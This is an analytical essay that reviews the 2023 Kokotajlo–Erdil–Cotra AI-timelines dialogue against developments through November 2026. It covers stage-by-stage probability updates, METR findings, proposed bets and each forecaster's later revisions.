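Superintelligence did not arrive in the third quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo had said in early 2025 that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median. In a 2026 comment he wrote that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late. His main reservation was that AI did not yet have true continual learning, although companies were updating their models about once a month. When others questioned his assessment, he accepted that stage 3 was arguably a better description, but thought stage 4 was closer. Erdil had complained in 2023 that the stages were too vague to tell whether they had happened, and he now counted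 that complaint among his successful predictions.

Another suggestion in the same exchange was to multiply all of Kokotajlo's intervals by 1.7. Stage 2 then falls in the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 made agents a big deal. Stage 3 falls at the end of 2025, when at least one user became comfortable leaving AI-written code unreviewed, and stage 4 falls in the last quarter of 2026. Stage 5 would come in about September 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2028. The adjustment lengthens the scenario by nearly two years. Kokotajlo has said that his real forecast in 2023 would have been the scenario stretched by one or two years, so he was about right on the early stages, or slightly too fast.

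The best evidence on stage 4 comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to Anthropic's use of AI. If AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, it raised the pace by 50 to 100% in a year, on top of any help it was already giving researchers. That is close to the doubled productivity in Kokotajlo's scenario, but about a year later than the date he gave.

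Kokotajlo had denied that doubling the speed of AI research is as hard as raising AI's economic value from $100 billion to $10 trillion a year. Anthropic's pace doubled when the two leading companies' combined revenue was still closer to $100 billion than to $10 trillion. This favours his side of the argument, although revenue is an imperfect measure of economic value and the evidence covers only one company's progress on one kind of task.

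Stage 5, in which AI does almost all AI research and development, has not happened. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Such rapid growth makes the remaining gap look smaller, but companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter may take longer than the first.

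### Remote work itself

After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil came up with a test that is much closer to the remote-work question than any of the stages. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments that he needed engineers to carry out. He expected that AI assistants could probably replace the engineers within four years, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. According to Kokotajlo, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years. Neither deadline has passed, but the coding results of 2026 strongly favour Kokotajlo's forecast.

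Steve Newman's objection about week-long software projects is also much weaker now. A working week of about 40 hours is within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon and well below Cotra's guess for the end of 2026. But a system with a 50% time horizon of one week would fail half of its week-long assignments, and an employer could not replace an engineer with it unless checking the work and trying again were cheap.

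Workplace evidence is harder to use because most statistics measure how much people use AI, not what it could do. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. The low share and the lack of large effects on employment are compatible with quite different levels of AI capability.

Erdil thought that incoherence over long chains of thought, trouble with complex code and poor research judgement might hold AI engineers back. The first two weaknesses have shrunk a great deal, at least in software, but the third has shrunk less. In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence still described AI as worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions in mathematics.

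Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research depends on it even less than mathematics does. Labs mostly want to know which training recipe works best, and an agent can find out by trying recipes one after another. This is a good reason to expect AI research to speed up before AI can do everything a researcher does. It is less helpful for the remote-work question, because many remote jobs involve managing people, negotiating or deciding what a client needs. There is no quick test of whether an agent has done these well.

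## Have they changed their forecasts as they said they would?

When Kokotajlo set out his six stages in 2023, he asked how everyone's forecasts would change if each stage came true. All three participants gave a probability of "AGI by 2027" at the start of the scenario and after each stage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever a capable person can do, but the three never settled on a definition. Their answers, in per cent, were:

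| | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Rise in odds, start to stage 4 | Rise in odds, stage 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 6 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 95 | 7 times | 44 times |
| Cotra | 20 | 28 | 37 | 50 | 75 | 87 | 12 times | 2 times |
| Kokotajlo | 50 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 90 | 95 | 9 times | 2 times |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 30% is 3 to 7 and 75% is 3 to 1. They are useful here because the participants started with such different probabilities. Going from 6% to 30% takes much stronger evidence than going from 50% to 74%, although both are rises of 24 percentage points.

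By stage 4, when millions of people treat AI as a coworker, all three would have raised their odds by broadly similar factors, even though their medians for remote work ranged from 4 to 40 years. They differ most at stage 5, when AI does basically all the machine learning research at the company that made it. Cotra spread her updates fairly evenly across the stages, because she found the whole scenario plausible and mainly doubted whether each stage would arrive with so little extra computing power and practical work. Erdil would make most of his update only once AI research was automated.

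Erdil's 95% surprised Cotra. She thought that someone who expected AGI to take several decades should still allow about ten years after AI had begun speeding up research. Erdil replied that he had taken stage 5 to mean AI doing basically all the work of running a lab, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. If AI did only the research, his figure would be below 95% and might be little or no higher than at stage 4. The factor of 44 therefore depends on his broad reading of stage 5. AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research is progress towards the narrower version, which Erdil said might barely change his forecast.

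### Video games and a possible bet

Erdil also agreed to a test that did not involve AI research. One of the others asked him to imagine a system trained to pick up new video games, using platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The system then becomes decent at a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, after the equivalent of an hour's play. Erdil said he would probably update substantially towards the others' view if he saw that in 2025. According to Habryka's closing summary, which all three endorsed, strong transfer of this kind would move Erdil's timelines towards Cotra's, and Cotra's towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself.

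The change of genre makes this a good test. Stage 3 also had AI playing some video games decently on the first try, but Erdil assumed those games would mostly resemble ones in its training data. That helps explain why stage 3 raised his probability only from 12% to 15%.

A reader later suggested SIMA, a research agent that Google DeepMind released in 2024, as evidence. SIMA carried out short instructions in several 3D games. This is some evidence of transfer, but carrying out short instructions is much easier than working out how to play an unfamiliar type of game well.

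According to Patel, Erdil predicted in November 2026 that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, by the following year. This is more demanding than the 2023 test in one way, since Steam sells games of nearly every kind, but an AI could meet it by practising each game for thousands of hours. It would be strong evidence of transfer only if the AI learned quickly. Still, people who expect strong evidence soon should make most of the change to their forecasts before it arrives, so Erdil's current forecast probably already includes some of the update he promised.

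Erdil and Kokotajlo also said they would change their views based on the outcome of a possible bet about Kokotajlo's machine learning experiments. If AI assistants could do engineers' work on most of his ideas within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo wrote up these terms after a dinner with Erdil, who confirmed that the summary was accurate.

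The experiments Kokotajlo had in mind included tests for dangerous abilities and studies of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. In one type, a second program rewords the reasoning to test whether the model was relying on something hidden in the original wording. Such experiments can be fairly small, so he would not need an AI that could build a frontier model. The four years run out around the end of 2027, and the result depends on whether he can get most of his experiments built and running, not on a benchmark score.

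One reader offered to pay Kokotajlo $10,000 if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028, in return for the same amount from him if it did not. Kokotajlo declined because he expected money to be worth much less to him after AGI, so even a bet at his own median date would favour the other side. He had already made several bets on AI timelines, worth about $1,000 in total and due in 2027 and 2030, to show that he was serious. He had also put off repaying student loans and financed a car over as long a period as possible.

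### Revisions since 2023

The participants have not kept forecasting the same event, so the dates in this table are not directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | Median 40 years away |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | Complete automation of remote jobs | Median 30 years away, about 2055 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
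| November 2023 | Cotra | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | Median 13 years away |
| Early 2025 | Cotra | Transformative AI, loosely defined | Roughly halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's |
| March 2026 | Cotra | METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours, up from 24 |
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | Median 4 years away |
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median still 2027 |
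| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | The AI takeoff in *AI 2027* | Median somewhat later than the scenario |
| By early 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that does AI research autonomously | Early 2030s |
| By early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Around 2034 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

In his first revision, by early 2025, Erdil cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30 because he thought progress had been faster than he expected, especially in revenue. He might have divided his median by two or three if he had considered only mathematics and revenue, but he saw AI's agency, planning and ability to stay coherent over long tasks as still fairly "on trend". This reasoning was consistent with his 2023 doubts.

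In reply, a commenter pointed out that the trend itself was steep. METR's time horizon was about 40 minutes and had been doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate it would have reached two or three hours by February 2026, but METR's central estimate for that month was several times higher. Agents' ability to do long software tasks therefore grew much faster than the trend in the year after Erdil's comment, which weakens his main reason for changing his forecast only slightly.

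Erdil has since made a larger revision. His median for full automation is 2040, about 15 years earlier than his early 2025 median for remote jobs. The real change is probably bigger, because full automation sounds broader than automating remote jobs and so should come later. When he made the new forecast, 2040 was about as far away as Cotra's median was in 2023. He had said he would roughly share that forecast of Cotra's if he fully trusted the compute-centric model.

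Cotra changed her forecast sooner. In early 2025, the reviewer of Habryka's post described his own timelines as about the geometric mean of hers and Kokotajlo's from the dialogue. Cotra wrote that hers were now similar or very slightly longer. The geometric mean of Kokotajlo's 4 years and her 13 is about 7 years, which would put her new median in the early 2030s.

Her main reason was that agents had improved unexpectedly fast, and people seemed to be getting real use out of them. She also decided to defer heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understood the same arguments as she did but had used the latest models much more. She gave less weight to staff at AI companies. They had the most hands-on experience, but she thought they reasoned less rigorously about the arguments, and some had a record of predicting AGI too early.

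Cotra did not shorten her timelines further because useful AI assistants for everyday tasks had not arrived. She told Kokotajlo that if they had too, her timelines would be the same as his. She had also heard that AI was making people only 5 to 30% more productive, and thought it somewhat aggressive to expect a tenfold boost within a couple of years. In March 2026, after METR's new results, she shortened her timelines for agents again.

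Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both earlier and later. In early 2025 he kept 2027 as his median for AGI because two surprises roughly cancelled out. Agents were doing better on benchmarks than he had expected, but companies were releasing big new models more slowly and seemed to be running short of text to train them on. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI would do extremely well on tests of research engineering and write machine learning papers by itself, though the papers would be buggy and mostly unimportant. He thought that about two years later AI might do such research reliably enough for progress to speed up sharply.

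Kokotajlo's date soon moved later. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, that the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median was somewhat later, although nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for takeoff. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its most likely year can come well before its median, so *AI 2027* never quite stated when the team thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived.

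Kokotajlo later judged that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that he revised his forecasts to the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and around 2034 for superintelligence. In 2023 he had expected AGI in 2027 and superintelligence within about a year of it, so his superintelligence forecast moved back by roughly six years.

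By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that his group had said it would update in both directions. By November he again thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, so such reversals can be a sign of good forecasting rather than indecision. Erdil and Cotra have revised their forecasts towards faster progress each time, which suggests that their first revisions were too small. There are too few revisions to be confident of this, and the same surprising events affected both forecasters, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

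### The November 2026 debate

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their remaining differences on a podcast on 27 November 2026. The host, Patel, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought this gap was not very large, and that either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

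They disagree mostly about whether there will be a software-only singularity. Erdil said this would require the feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before running out, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He did not think the evidence was strong enough to expect this, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their research fully in 2027 or, if not then, in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, though he is less sure of this. Today's systems need far more data than people to learn a new skill, but he expects researchers, by then mostly AI systems, to overcome that weakness fairly quickly. This is close to his argument in 2023. He was also describing what would happen unless someone substantially slowed the AI companies down.

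Erdil's doubt is also much the same as in 2023. He could accept that AI would do more and more research, but not that this alone would quickly lead to AI that could do everything else. His 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is consistent with his 2040 median for full automation if he puts most of his probability on slower progress, with AI still limited by a lack of chips, data and practical experience.

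Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are much closer than they were. At the start of the 2023 scenario, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. On the new question, if Kokotajlo is only slightly above 50%, his odds are about four times Erdil's. But their central dates are still more than a decade apart, because Kokotajlo expects the decisive events within the next few years.

### Current views and the stage-4 commitments

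In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, which makes it possible to check the commitments from the dialogue. Erdil had said he would be at 30% by that stage, Cotra at 75% and Kokotajlo at 90%. A commenter suggested that all three were now below these numbers.

The delay matters less because the new question also has a later deadline. In the scenario, stage 4 came in the third quarter of 2025, a little over two years before the end of 2027. Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the new question in November 2026, also a little over two years before its deadline. But the new question is about AI that exceeds every human expert after an intelligence explosion. That is a higher standard than many definitions of AGI, so both men should give it a lower probability.

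Kokotajlo also accepted that the world might be between stages 3 and 4. Erdil's 2023 answers for those stages were 15% and 30%, and his current figure of about 20% falls between them. Kokotajlo's were 70% and 90%. His "over 50%" could be consistent with those only if he meant well over 50% or if the harder question accounts for the difference. Cotra's were 50% and 75%, but her newer forecasts are about other things, so they don't show whether she has kept to those answers.

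Erdil explained why he was below 30%. He no longer remembered how he had interpreted stage 4, but he suspected he had pictured something more impressive than what happened. Progress by 2026 seemed to him to be at the 75th to 80th percentile of his 2023 expectations, meaning it was faster than in about three-quarters of the futures he had considered. He thought an update from 6% to 30% would have required at least the 90th percentile.

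The arithmetic supports him on this. If reaching stage 4 on time would raise the chance of AGI from 6% to 30%, then stage 4 can have had at most a 20% chance of happening on time, because a higher chance would by itself have put the original chance of AGI above 6%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo. Reaching stage 4 on time should therefore surprise Erdil much more than Kokotajlo, and reaching it late or only partly should change Erdil's forecast less.

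For Kokotajlo, too, time passing without AGI is evidence. In a comment under Habryka's post, he accepted a year-by-year breakdown of his AGI forecast after lowering the figure for 2024. It gave about a 39% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. If he had since learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the same breakdown would give about a 27% chance by the end of 2028 and a median of around 2033. He now gives more than a 50% chance to a harder event by the end of 2028, so he must have treated the progress of the last three years as strong evidence for fast timelines, even though AGI has not come in the years when he thought it most likely.
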